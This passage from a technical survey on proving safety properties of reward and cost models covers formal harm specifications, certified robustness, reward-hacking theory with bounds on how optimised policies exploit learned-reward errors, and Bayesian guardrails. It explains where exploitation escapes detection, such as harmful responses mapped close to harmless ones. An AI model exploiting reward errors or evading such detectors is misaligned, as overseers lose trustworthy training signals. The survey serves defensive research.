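| Monotonicity in a harm feature | If two inputs differ only in that the feature is higher in one, that one does not get a higher score | The feature tracks harm |
| Stability under paraphrase | The score changes by at most ε for every paraphrase on a list | The list covers the paraphrases people use, and each keeps the meaning |
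| Bounded score change | Two scores differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs' embeddings, the vectors that represent their text | Distance reflects meaning |

The toy model is monotonic for all inputs, because raising x₂ lowers the first term or leaves it unchanged, and never reduces the penalty in the second. Monotonicity is a claim about two runs of the same network, which the contest's original specification language could not express directly. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, released in 2026, can describe several networks at once. A model that gives every input the same score satisfies all three, just as it satisfied the every-input claim, so a developer also needs a claim about accuracy.

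Stability under paraphrase has come closest to a working benchmark. The safeNLP benchmark, described by Kaulen and colleagues, uses a language model to turn sentences into vectors of 30 numbers and a network with about 4,000 parameters to classify the vectors. One of its two datasets concerns harmful medical advice. For each sentence in the positive class, the benchmark's designers generated variations with the same meaning by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the sentence. They drew the smallest box around the resulting vectors, and a verifier has to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof covers all of these variations, but a new paraphrase may still fall outside the box, because the verifier does not examine the language model that produces the vectors.

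Similar wording also doesn't reliably indicate similar meaning. Adding the single word "not" to an instruction can turn dangerous advice into a warning. A stability requirement that covered this edit would force the reward model to give both versions similar scores.

### Why "harmful text scores low" resists formal statement

Formal specifications are built from basic statements that are plainly true or false in each situation. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard framework, in which a labelling function lists the true statements for every state of the system. Its example is a robot that must never enter an occupied conference room. The rule has a definite meaning because "in the conference room" and "occupied" have obvious labels.

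To specify that harmful text scores low, a developer would need a function that labels text as harmful. Developers train reward models because nobody can write that function down. If they use a second classifier to label the text, a proof shows only that the two networks agree, and both may miss the same harms. If they use a list of banned phrases, the proof covers only text containing those phrases.

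Kezins and colleagues tried to define harm by example, using boxes drawn around a guardrail classifier's internal representations of known harmful texts. Such a box is easy to check, since the lowest value that a final layer with weights w and bias b can take within limits l and u is b + Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ). The definition is weaker, because the Llama classifier's box contained only 23% of the harmful examples not used to draw it, and even a successful proof would not have covered the other 77%.

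They also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful examples, and calculated how much of each distribution scored above the threshold. The figures were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its figure to 100%, but its accuracy on test cases fell from 90% to 70.5%. These percentages are exact for the fitted distributions, but they are weak evidence of how the models would score a kind of harm absent from the examples, such as help with weapons when the examples are all toxic remarks.

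### Certificates for reward models, and proofs from interpretability

Certified-robustness work on reward models themselves is scarce, and the clearest case concerns the final layer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives how far that layer can change before a response's advantage changes sign. The advantage is the response's score minus the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, and its sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. If the layer is linear and the response's internal representation is at distance d from the group's average, changing the weights by a vector of length ρ moves the advantage by at most ρd. An advantage of 0.6 at a distance of 3 therefore keeps its sign for every change shorter than 0.2.

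This certificate covers only errors smaller than the radius in the learned weights of one layer. It does not cover changes to the text. The same work uses random sampling to examine noise in the whole network and in the input embeddings, which can provide evidence of robustness but not a proof.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers, may make shorter proofs possible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. A brute-force proof runs the network on every list. Understanding the mechanism lets the prover treat many lists together, although small unexplained errors add up and loosen the bound. Correctness on this task can be defined in a few symbols, but harm has no such specification,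 and even a full account of how a reward model works would not by itself supply one.

### A machine-checked theorem about preferences

One attempt to avoid defining harm is to require only that a reward model's preferences be rational. The classic result comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who considered preferences between lotteries over outcomes. Their theorem assumes four axioms:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two lotteries.
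- Transitivity: someone who ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, ranks p at least as high as r.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixtures of p and r are better than q and others are worse.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order.

By the theorem, such a person ranks lotteries by their average utility under some utility function, which is unique up to its zero point and unit. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, then B has utility 0.6 for someone who is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C.

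In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) develops this theory in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step of a proof. In a section on reward learning, Li promises provable guarantees through a certificate with three conditions: the preference dataset has sufficient coverage, contains no contradictions, and agrees with the learned model. From these conditions, Li concludes that the model's preferences are rational.

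The code supports much less than that. "Sufficient coverage" means that the dataset contains at least one comparison, and "no contradictions" rules out only a pair recorded in both directions, so a cycle of three preferences would pass. "Rational" covers completeness and transitivity but omits the other two axioms. The code declares the certificate as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, as Li acknowledges in the appendix.

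For a model that ranks lotteries by average utility, the conclusion holds without any data, because any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive. But Lean treats that ranking rule in the code as a default that a user can replace. Suppose a user replaces it with a relation that holds for only one pair of lotteries, and supplies a dataset containing just that pair. All three conditions hold, but the relation is not complete. The axiom as printed is therefore false for some models, and a user can prove anything in Lean from a false axiom.

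A safety condition elsewhere in the code is empty for a different reason. It requires that for any lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery that the AI system ranks at least as high. Every lottery ranks at least as high as itself, so the condition always holds, even for a system that seeks catastrophe. Lean's checker accepts the definition because it is well formed, and cannot detect that it doesn't match the accompanying text.

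Even if the code were corrected, satisfying the four axioms would still not make a reward model safe, because they require only that its preferences be coherent and don't specify which outcomes are good. If a model satisfies all four and ranks the most harmful outcome last, reversing the sign of every score produces a model that also satisfies them but ranks that outcome first.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

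Dalrymple and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* extends verification from a single network to its effects on the world. Its framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Each component can be more or less rigorous. The verifier may bound the probability of harm, for example, as a Bayesian verifier would if its prior gave some probability to the true hypothesis.

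For a chat assistant, the specification might state that no user obtains a working recipe for a nerve agent. The world model would have to predict what readers do with an answer, since the same paragraph may help both a chemistry teacher and a poisoner. A reward model scores only the text, so a proof about its scores could be only one step in proving that the specification holds.

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* challenges the world model, arguing that proofs can at best cover rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods, and that the threats people fear most are too complex to model. The framework partly addresses this by requiring world models to represent uncertainty. A model that allows more outcomes than can really occur still supports a sound proof, just as a loose interval does, but it has the same drawback. If the model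 allows that any reader might misuse any chemistry answer, the only assistant that provably meets the specification is one that refuses all chemistry questions.

In robotics, Corsi and colleagues obtained useful certificates by limiting the specification to collisions and boundaries that sensors can detect. But Marzari and colleagues report that verifying behavior over many steps is much harder than checking single decisions, because approximation errors grow with the time horizon and because combining a model of the environment with a specification about sequences of events can make the system exponentially larger.

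Another objection is that nobody can verify a network with billions of parameters. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems* proposes using AI to extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove properties of that code. This would help wherever the network's knowledge reduces to a compact program with a clear requirement, such as a controller that must keep a pump below a certain pressure. It is much less promising for a reward model, which is meant to capture judgements that people have been unable to reduce to rules.

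### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems now routinely write machine-checked proofs in research mathematics, which strengthens the case that proof-writing labour need not hold verification back. An AI prover doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a small checker inspects every step of its work. The prover could devise tighter bounds for attention layers, or find structure in a network that reduces a billion cases to a few. However, a fact about 8 billion trained weights may have no proof much shorter than checking the cases, whereas a mathematical conjecture often has a short proof that takes ingenuity to find. And if C gives some rewording a cost below 0, no prover can establish the claim for every input.

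AI helps less with the specification, but it can test one as well as draft it. A developer could ask it to search for absurd models that satisfy a proposed definition of safety: one that gives every response the same score, one with all its preferences reversed, or one that seeks catastrophe. Each would have exposed a flaw described above before anyone attempted a proof. Such a search can show that a specification permits too much, but someone still has to recognise that the model it finds is unsafe. For the toy reward model, an AI prover could instantly verify that the score is at most −0.5 when x₂ is at least 0.5, but whether every harmful text has an x₂ of at least 0.5 depends on what people count as harm.

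## From reward error to the behaviour of an optimised policy

The company's policy claim, that at most 1 in 1,000 responses to users is harmful, depends on how much optimisation can magnify the errors of the cost model C. Most of the theory is about rewards, where higher is better, but it also applies to costs with the sign reversed.

### Any imperfect reward misranks some policies

An imperfect reward would be harmless if it never ranked two policies in the wrong order. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues studied when a reward can meet this condition. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their two main theorems and corrects the second.

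The first theorem covers any set that contains some policy together with every small variation on it. On such a set, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Suppose an assistant can give answer A, B or C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and learned rewards of 1, 0 and 0. If the assistant must always give the same answer, the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, although the learned reward scores B and C the same. If it may choose at random, they can. Giving A 49% of the time and C otherwise has a lower true value than always giving B (0.98 against 1) but a higher learned value (0.49 against 0).

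The second, more encouraging theorem shows that for a finite set of policies, every reward function has an imperfect stand-in that is useful (it does not value all policies equally) and never contradicts the original. The 2026 correction adds the condition that the policies do not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two possible answers, the probability of the first determines the policy. Every useful reward then either rises or falls with that probability, so any two useful rewards agree or disagree completely.

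*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a new, more general proof of the first theorem. If a small change to a policy raises its value under one reward and lowers it under the other, the original and changed policies form a misranked pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the two rewards must rank all policies in the set alike. The argument still works for a set of policies that are all close to the best, so restricting the set to good policies does not remove the problem.

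Reward distances can limit how much true reward is lost through a misranking, which these theorems do not. For single responses, a developer can subtract each prompt's average score from both rewards, then rescale both so that the best and worst policies differ by 1. If the two standardised rewards differ by at most d on every response, a policy that the learned reward prefers can be worse under the standardised true reward by at most 2d. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) built a family of such distances, called STARC, for tasks with many steps. They proved upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so a large distance guarantees that some misranking loses a lot of true reward.

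Nobody can measure d, because it covers every possible response. EPIC, an earlier distance from Gleave and colleagues (2020), is instead defined over a chosen distribution. It equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the standardised rewards. Suppose a learned reward is perfect except that it overrates 1 response in 10,000 by 10 standard deviations. The EPIC distance is only 0.05, yet a policy could learn to give that response every time. EPIC's regret bound therefore includes a factor for how much more often a situation arises under the policy than under the chosen distribution.

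### The central inequality

Let r̂ be the learned reward and r the true one, both between 0 and 1, and let e = r̂ − r be the error. Let D be the distribution of prompts and responses on which the developer trained the reward model, and let w(x, y) be the density ratio, the number of times more often the optimised policy produces a pair than D does. Tang and colleagues bound the gap between learned and true value in three steps:

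1. The gap is the average of e over the policy's own responses.
2. This equals the average of w · e over D. An error on a response that the policy produces 50 times as often counts 50 times as much.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares.

The result is

| learned value − true value | ≤ κ · ε, where κ = √(average of w² over D) and ε = √(average of e² over D)

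Here κ is the coverage coefficient √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from D. κ is 1 when the two distributions are identical.

Equality holds when the error is proportional to the density ratio, so the worst reward model overrates the responses that the policy has learned to favour. Suppose answer B makes up 1% of the training responses and answer A the rest, and the optimised policy gives B half the time. Then κ is 5.03. If the reward model overrates B by 0.995 and A by 0.010, ε is 0.1 and the gap is 0.50, which equals κε.

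The range of the reward can prevent this. If B made up only 0.1% of the training responses, κε would be 1.58, but no error can exceed 1, so the largest gap that ε = 0.1 allows would be 0.55.

Best-of-n sampling has a coefficient that anyone can calculate. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, rank the original policy's responses by learned score. If there are no ties, best-of-n is n · u^(n−1) times as likely to return a response at percentile u (written as a fraction) as the original policy is. The average of the square of this ratio is n²/(2n − 1), so κ = n/√(2n − 1). For a mean squared error of 0.01, and a reward model trained on the original policy's responses, the bounds are:

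| Draws n | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient κ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 4.3 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 22.4 | 2.24 |

The bound is vacuous at 200 draws or more. Policies trained by reinforcement learning can move further from the reference. Since κ is always at least e^(KL/2), a policy 10 nats from the reference has a κ of at least 148 and a bound of at least 14.8. With this reward model, the bound is vacuous for any policy more than 4.6 nats from the reference.

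A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small coefficient either. If a policy gives a particular response 1% of the time and the reference gives it once in 10 billion times, the KL divergence is 0.17 nats but κ is 1,000. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is then far too loose, because the true gap is at most about 0.11, with up to 0.10 from the ordinary responses and 0.01 from the rare one.

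The developer also has to establish ε. Tang and colleagues point out that comparisons do not normally reveal the squared error against the true reward. If the developer obtained absolute ratings for 4,000 fresh responses and measured a squared error of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the true value at 0.029 with 95% confidence. The bound for best-of-4 would then rise from 0.15 to 0.26.

Comparisons are more useful for claims about improvement over the reference policy, because any error that depends only on the prompt cancels. If D consists of the reference policy's responses to the same mix of prompts, the error in the estimated improvement is at most √(κ² − 1) times the error that remains after centring each prompt's scores. For best-of-4 and a centred error of 0.1, this bound is 0.11. Lee and colleagues use centred errors in this way to turn their regression bounds into bounds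 on lost reward.

### The full bound

A developer estimates a policy's value from a finite number of prompts and often clips the KL penalty to stabilise training. Tang and colleagues account for both. The penalty uses the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probability for each response, and clipping limits this to between −τ and τ. With n prompts, K responses to each and penalty coefficient β, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

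| measured objective − true objective | ≤ (1 + 2βτ) · [ √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nK)) ] + κε + β · (average amount clipped)

The measured objective uses the learned reward in place of the true reward and a clipped penalty in place of the exact one. It differs from the true objective because of sampling error, reward error, and the distortion from clipping.

For a policy trained to imitate best-of-4, with ε = 0.1, β = 0.05, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, using 4,000 prompts and four responses to each gives a sampling part of 0.053, a reward part of 0.151 and a negligible clipping part, for a total of about 0.20. Using 400,000 prompts cuts the sampling part to 0.005, but the total is still 0.16 because adding evaluation prompts does not reduce the reward part.

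Clipping more tightly reduces the sampling part but increases the clipping part. With τ = 1 and the original 4,000 prompts, they are 0.039 and 0.006. Tang and colleagues show that the best threshold clips a share of responses equal to twice the expression in square brackets, or 7% here. For a fixed number of responses, the bound also favours new prompts over repeated answers. One response to each of 16,000 prompts would give a sampling part of 0.035 at τ = 5.

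Changes in what users ask affect the bound through κ, which is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a response coefficient. If dangerous requests rise from 0.1% of prompts in the training data to 2% in use, the prompt coefficient is 1.17, and the bound on the reward part for best-of-4 rises from 0.15 to 0.18.

### Rare harms need a different inequality

These numbers are much too large for the company's policy claim. Suppose the true cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and the assistant uses best-of-4 with an average learned cost of 0. The claim then requires κε to be at most 0.001, so the mean squared error must be below 0.00000044. If all of C's errors are harmful responses that it scores as harmless, it can miss at most 1 in 2.3 million of the original policy's responses.

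The Cauchy–Schwarz step gives a loose bound here because it takes the square root of a tiny error rate. Using the largest density ratio gives a tighter one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call this ratio the uniform coverage coefficient, and for best-of-n it is n. If a policy produces no response more than four times as often as the original policy does, it produces missed harms at most four times as often. The company therefore needs a miss rate of 1 in 4,000 under the original policy, not 1 in 2.3 million, provided that it also blocks every response that C flags.

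The zero-failure rule requires about 12,000 fresh responses from the original policy, with no missed harm among them, to establish that rate at 95% confidence. Testing the finished best-of-4 assistant directly would take only 3,000 responses with no missed harm. But the larger test covers every policy within the factor of four, including those the company has not trained yet, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same.

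Few trained policies are likely to stay within such a factor. For rewards between 0 and 1, the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective can multiply a response's probability by up to e^(1/β). This limit is below 4 only when β is above about 0.72, and it rises to about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Many reward models produce unbounded scores. Errors on rare responses can then do far more damage than they could on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effect of a KL penalty depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

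Return to the policy that keeps 99% of the reference's behaviour and devotes 1% to responses with extreme errors. If the reference gives such responses once in 10¹⁰ times, the KL divergence is 0.17 nats, and if it gives them once in 10²⁰ times, the divergence is 0.40. The learned reward that the policy gains depends on the size of the errors at those levels of rarity:

| Chance of an error above M | Gain at 0.17 nats | Gain at 0.40 nats |
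|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with standard deviation 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1/M³ | 22 | 46,000 |

In the second row, the policy gets an enormous learned reward with almost no KL divergence, while 99% of its responses are no better or worse than before. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed error, some policies reach arbitrarily high learned reward with no more true reward than the base model. With light-tailed error, loosening the KL penalty lets optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true reward.

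Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. This is reassuring for those models, but a company cannot assume that a new model's error is also light-tailed. Clipping the scores to a fixed range removes the unlimited gains, although a harmful response may still receive the top score.

A chi-squared penalty is safer than a KL penalty in this respect. Errors with a 1/M³ tail have a finite mean square, so the bound κε still applies. In the two cases above, κ is 1,000 and 100 million, so a penalty on κ would rule out both policies.

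### Whether true reward peaks only once

Developers often look for the amount of optimisation at which true reward peaks, as the gold score did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would make this search easy. As the number of draws in best-of-n increases, true reward either moves in only one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it changes direction, it either rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking, or falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking. The theorem also covers other methods if stronger optimisation always shifts probability towards higher learned scores in a regular way.

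As printed, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose a response is good if its learned score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. A single draw is good 40% of the time, best-of-3 61%, best-of-50 only 5%, and best-of-5,000 99%, so average true reward rises, falls and then rises again. The single-peak result does hold for best-of-n if average true reward, as a function of learned score, rises and then falls at most once. A developer who relies on the result should check this condition with labelled responses, especially among the highest scores.

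Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of true rewards to find the turning point. In one experiment, they made the learned and true rewards disagree only on the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a prompt. With about 50 or more draws, choosing among the candidates with a tuned amount of randomness gave 10% more true reward than always taking the one with the highest score. In another experiment, they trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one. The best setting avoided the later decline in true reward. Where the learned reward conflicted with the true one throughout, the best choice was not to optimise at all.

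Slow training can also make a poor reward model look safe. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model barely separates the responses a policy usually gives, training takes a long time to raise true reward, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Their lower bound on this time scales as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises the bound tenfold. A policy that has barely changed has a coverage coefficient near 1, but the coefficient will rise if training continues.

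### Pessimism

The coverage coefficient reflects a real limit on what any developer can do with an imperfect reward. Huang and colleagues consider all methods that draw responses from a reference policy and query a learned reward. For every such method and every achievable κ of at least 4, they construct a case where some policy with a coverage coefficient of at most κ outperforms the method by at least κε/4. With κ = 5.7 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.14.

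Best-of-n does not reach this limit in general. Huang and colleagues' bound has one term that shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good response, and another that grows as ε√n, because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates. At the best n, the bound on the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, so reducing the error a thousandfold reduces the bound only a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n can do better in the worst case.

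Pessimism can guarantee a minimum reward for the chosen policy. In its classic form, the developer collects every reward function in the model class that fits the data well, using a set large enough to contain the true reward with probability 1 − δ. The developer then judges each policy by its lowest value under any function in the set. Suppose the reward for answer A ranges from 0.65 to 0.75 across the set, and the reward for the rarely seen answer B ranges from 0.5 to 1. An ordinary developer might choose B for its midpoint of 0.75. A pessimistic developer chooses A and can guarantee a reward of at least 0.65 with probability 1 − δ.

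If the confidence set contains the true reward, the chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value. It falls short of any other policy's true value by at most the amount by which functions in the set can underrate that other policy. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy, and errors on bad policies do not weaken the guarantee. The guarantee depends on realizability, because if the true reward is outside the model class, the confidence set need not contain it and the guarantee no longer holds.

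Huang and colleagues achieve a similar effect without constructing a set. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, maximises learned reward minus a chi-squared penalty, which multiplies each response's probability by

max( (r̂ − λ)/β, 0 )

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If learned scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, then λ is 0.8. The method never returns a response scored below 0.8, and it returns those at the very top 10 times as often as the reference does. Its coverage coefficient is 2.6 whether it draws a thousand candidates or a million, whereas best-of-1,000 has a coefficient of 22.4.

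The pessimistic method provably matches the lower limit up to a constant factor, without assuming that the true reward belongs to a model class. However, the developer must know roughly how large ε is and how well the reference covers good responses, since the ideal β is ε/κ. The theorem also does not give the constant, so it is more useful for choosing a method than for justifying a number in a public claim. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as the number of draws grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not fall.

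### Coverage of features instead of responses

The density ratio treats every response as unrelated to every other. A developer who assumes that rewards are linear in known features can do much better, because errors on familiar responses then limit errors on new ones. Let φ be the vector of a response's features, Σ the average of φφᵀ over the training distribution, and φ̄ the average features of the policy's responses. If both rewards are linear in φ, the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives

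| learned value − true value | ≤ √( φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄ ) · ε

Suppose half the training responses have features (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1). A policy that always gives a new response with features (0.5, 0.5) has an infinite density ratio, but its feature coefficient is 1. A response with features (2, 0) has a coefficient of 2.8, and one with a third feature that never occurred in training has no bound. These results rely heavily on the assumption that the reward is linear in the features. A linear reward cannot represent harm that depends on a combination of features, such as a dangerous topic together with practical detail.

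Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, also assume linear rewards, but they study the error that comes from training on a limited number of prompts when the true reward for every response is known. They prove that the trained policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n with n prompts, if the features in those prompts cover almost all of the feature space. Stochastic gradient training adds a term that shrinks as T^(−1/8) with the number of steps T, so halving that term takes 256 times as many steps.

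Under the stronger assumption that features vary in every direction for every policy, they prove that training exactly recovers the true reward's weights if n is large enough. With 1,000 features, and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, their formula requires at least 2.7 trillion prompts at 95% confidence. Because the reward is known, the theorem bounds only sampling and training error, not a reward model's errors.

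A related idea penalises responses with unusual features. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to compress each response into a small set of numbers that predict preferences. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, they observe that responses which exploit the reward model lie far from ordinary ones in this space. Their penalty uses the Mahalanobis distance, which resembles the feature coefficient but measures distance from the average response. They state that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the compressed space.

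The same distance can help detect exploitation during training. If ordinary responses follow a bell-shaped distribution, 1% of them will exceed the threshold that Miao and colleagues suggest, so a much higher share suggests that the policy is exploiting the reward model. The method depends on exploitative responses being outliers, so it would neither penalise nor flag a harmful response that the compression maps close to harmless ones.

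### Training against every correlated reward

Correlation between the learned and true rewards can replace the squared error. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) assume only that the two have a correlation of ρ on the reference policy's behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do well under the worst reward function that satisfies this condition. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let m be the learned reward of the new policy. Their theorem states that

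true improvement ≥ ρ · m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²)

where χ² is κ² − 1. The worst-case true reward combines the learned reward with a penalty proportional to the density ratio, which is the same pattern as in the equality case of the central inequality. Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, ORPO, penalises √χ² without subtracting m². That is stricter than necessary, because part of the policy's movement follows the learned reward, which has a known correlation with the true one.

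The theorem gives a simple test for whether best-of-n improves true reward. If developers convert learned scores to percentiles, best-of-2 improves true reward whenever the percentiles correlate positively with it. To guarantee an improvement, the correlation must exceed 0.40 for best-of-4, 0.82 for best-of-16, and 0.95 for best-of-64. A company could estimate the correlation from rated responses, though it would have to allow for sampling error.

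Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a toy gardening task and RLHF. In the RLHF test, a reward model with 70 million parameters stood in for one with 8 billion. Their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's and remained competitive on true reward. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also evaluated each policy on 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations. Their policies had higher average returns and lower variance than ORPO's across most of the range of correlations.

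The theorem behind the worst-case figures requires that the policy never do anything the reference policy never does. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that broke this condition from the worst-case returns and reported separately how often they occurred. The true reward in those runs could be arbitrarily bad. The method must also estimate density ratios with a second network, whose error in their analysis shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of samples. The value of ρ is not known in advance, so they chose it by trying several values, between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the task.

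A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when that assumption held, but lost its advantage when the true reward included features the developer had left out. In a cost model, an omitted kind of harm is such a feature.

### Collecting new comparisons

The most direct way to reduce the coverage coefficient κ is to collect labels on the optimised policy's own responses. If a share s of the reward model's training distribution comes from that policy, no density ratio can exceed 1/s, so κ is at most 1/√s. If half the data comes from the optimised policy, κ is at most 1.41, even if the policy is 10 nats from the reference and κ was previously at least 148. If a tenth does, κ is at most 3.2. The developer still has to show that the retrained reward model has a small error on the new mixture.

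Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such data to correct a hand-written reward function. In each round they train a policy on the current reward, ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and learn a correction to add to the original reward. Where the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, their loss function favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred one, which suits rewards that are too high for a few actions.

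On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that a variant with extra exploration matches an earlier method's guarantee on total loss over all rounds, up to constants. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a true return that is linear in known features, and neither assumption fits a chat assistant.

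Each round of retraining also moves the policy again, so the final policy still needs its own held-out test.

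## Bayesian bounds that need the truth to have prior weight

A held-out test or a coverage bound applies to a whole policy, so the company has to renew it whenever the policy changes. A guardrail that checks each response before release could avoid this. It would estimate the probability that a response is harmful and block the response if the estimate were too high. But several theories may fit the data and still give very different estimates.

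Bengio and colleagues propose acting on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They illustrate this with a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that expert is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm cannot be lower than the correct expert's. Some theories fit the data better than others, so the mathematical task is to determine how implausible a theory must become before the guardrail can ignore it.

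In this framework, a theory τ assigns a probability to every possible dataset and gives a probability of harm for every response in every context. The learner starts with a prior P(τ) over a countable list of theories, and Bayes' rule updates it:

P(τ | data) is proportional to P(τ) · (probability of the data under τ)

The guarantees all require the list to contain the true theory, τ*, with a prior weight above zero.

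### Independent observations

If the observations are independent draws from the true theory τ*, its posterior weight tends to 1 as data accumulate, a property called posterior consistency. Each observation raises the log-odds of τ* against a rival τ by KL(τ*‖τ) on average. Suppose that 1% of responses draw a complaint, while a rival theory predicts 2%. Each response then adds 0.0031 nats on average. If the prior favoured the rival by 1,000 to 1, the two theories would have equal posterior weight after about 2,200 responses.

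The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its harm probability h, finds the theory τ̃ with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability. Once τ* has the largest posterior weight of all, this estimate is high enough:

P(τ* | data) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | data) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | data) · h(τ*)

The left-hand inequality holds because τ* has the largest weight, and the right-hand one holds because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | data) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

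The theorem guarantees that after some number of observations, τ* will have the highest posterior probability and keep it. That number depends on which theory is true, so the company cannot tell whether it has collected enough data.

The theorem also assumes that no two theories make identical predictions about the data. If two theories make the same predictions about every observation but give different probabilities of harm, their odds never change. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 0.25 and a harm probability of 0.9, and the other has a weight of 0.75 and a harm probability of 0.4. Multiplying weight by harm probability gives 0.225 for the true theory and 0.30 for the other, so the guardrail uses 0.4 no matter how much data arrives.

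If the list of theories omits the true one, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two false theories. Suppose one theory says heads comes up 75% of the time and the other says 25%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 75% theory by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so starting from even odds, five more heads than tails gives odds of 243 to 1. As the difference between heads and tails drifts up and down, the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one false theory and the other.

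### Observations that depend on earlier ones

A deployed assistant doesn't produce independent data, because its answers affect what users ask next and the guardrail affects which answers users see. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second set of results, in which each theory is a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations. In this setting, the posterior weight of the true theory need not tend to 1, but it is unlikely to ever fall very far.

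The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight, W = 1/P(τ* | data). Suppose two theories have equal weight, so W = 2. The true theory gives the next response a 20% chance of drawing a complaint, and the other gives it 60%. After a complaint, the true theory's weight falls to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and W rises to 4. Without a complaint, its weight rises to 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 and W falls to 1.5. Under the true theory's probabilities, the expected value of W after the response is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2, the same as before it.

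This happens in general because the true probability of each observation cancels. Let P*(z) be the probability of observation z under the truth, and M(z) its average probability over all theories, weighted by the posterior. Then

average of the next W = Σ P*(z) · M(z) / (P(τ* | data) · P*(z)) ≤ 1 / P(τ* | data) = W

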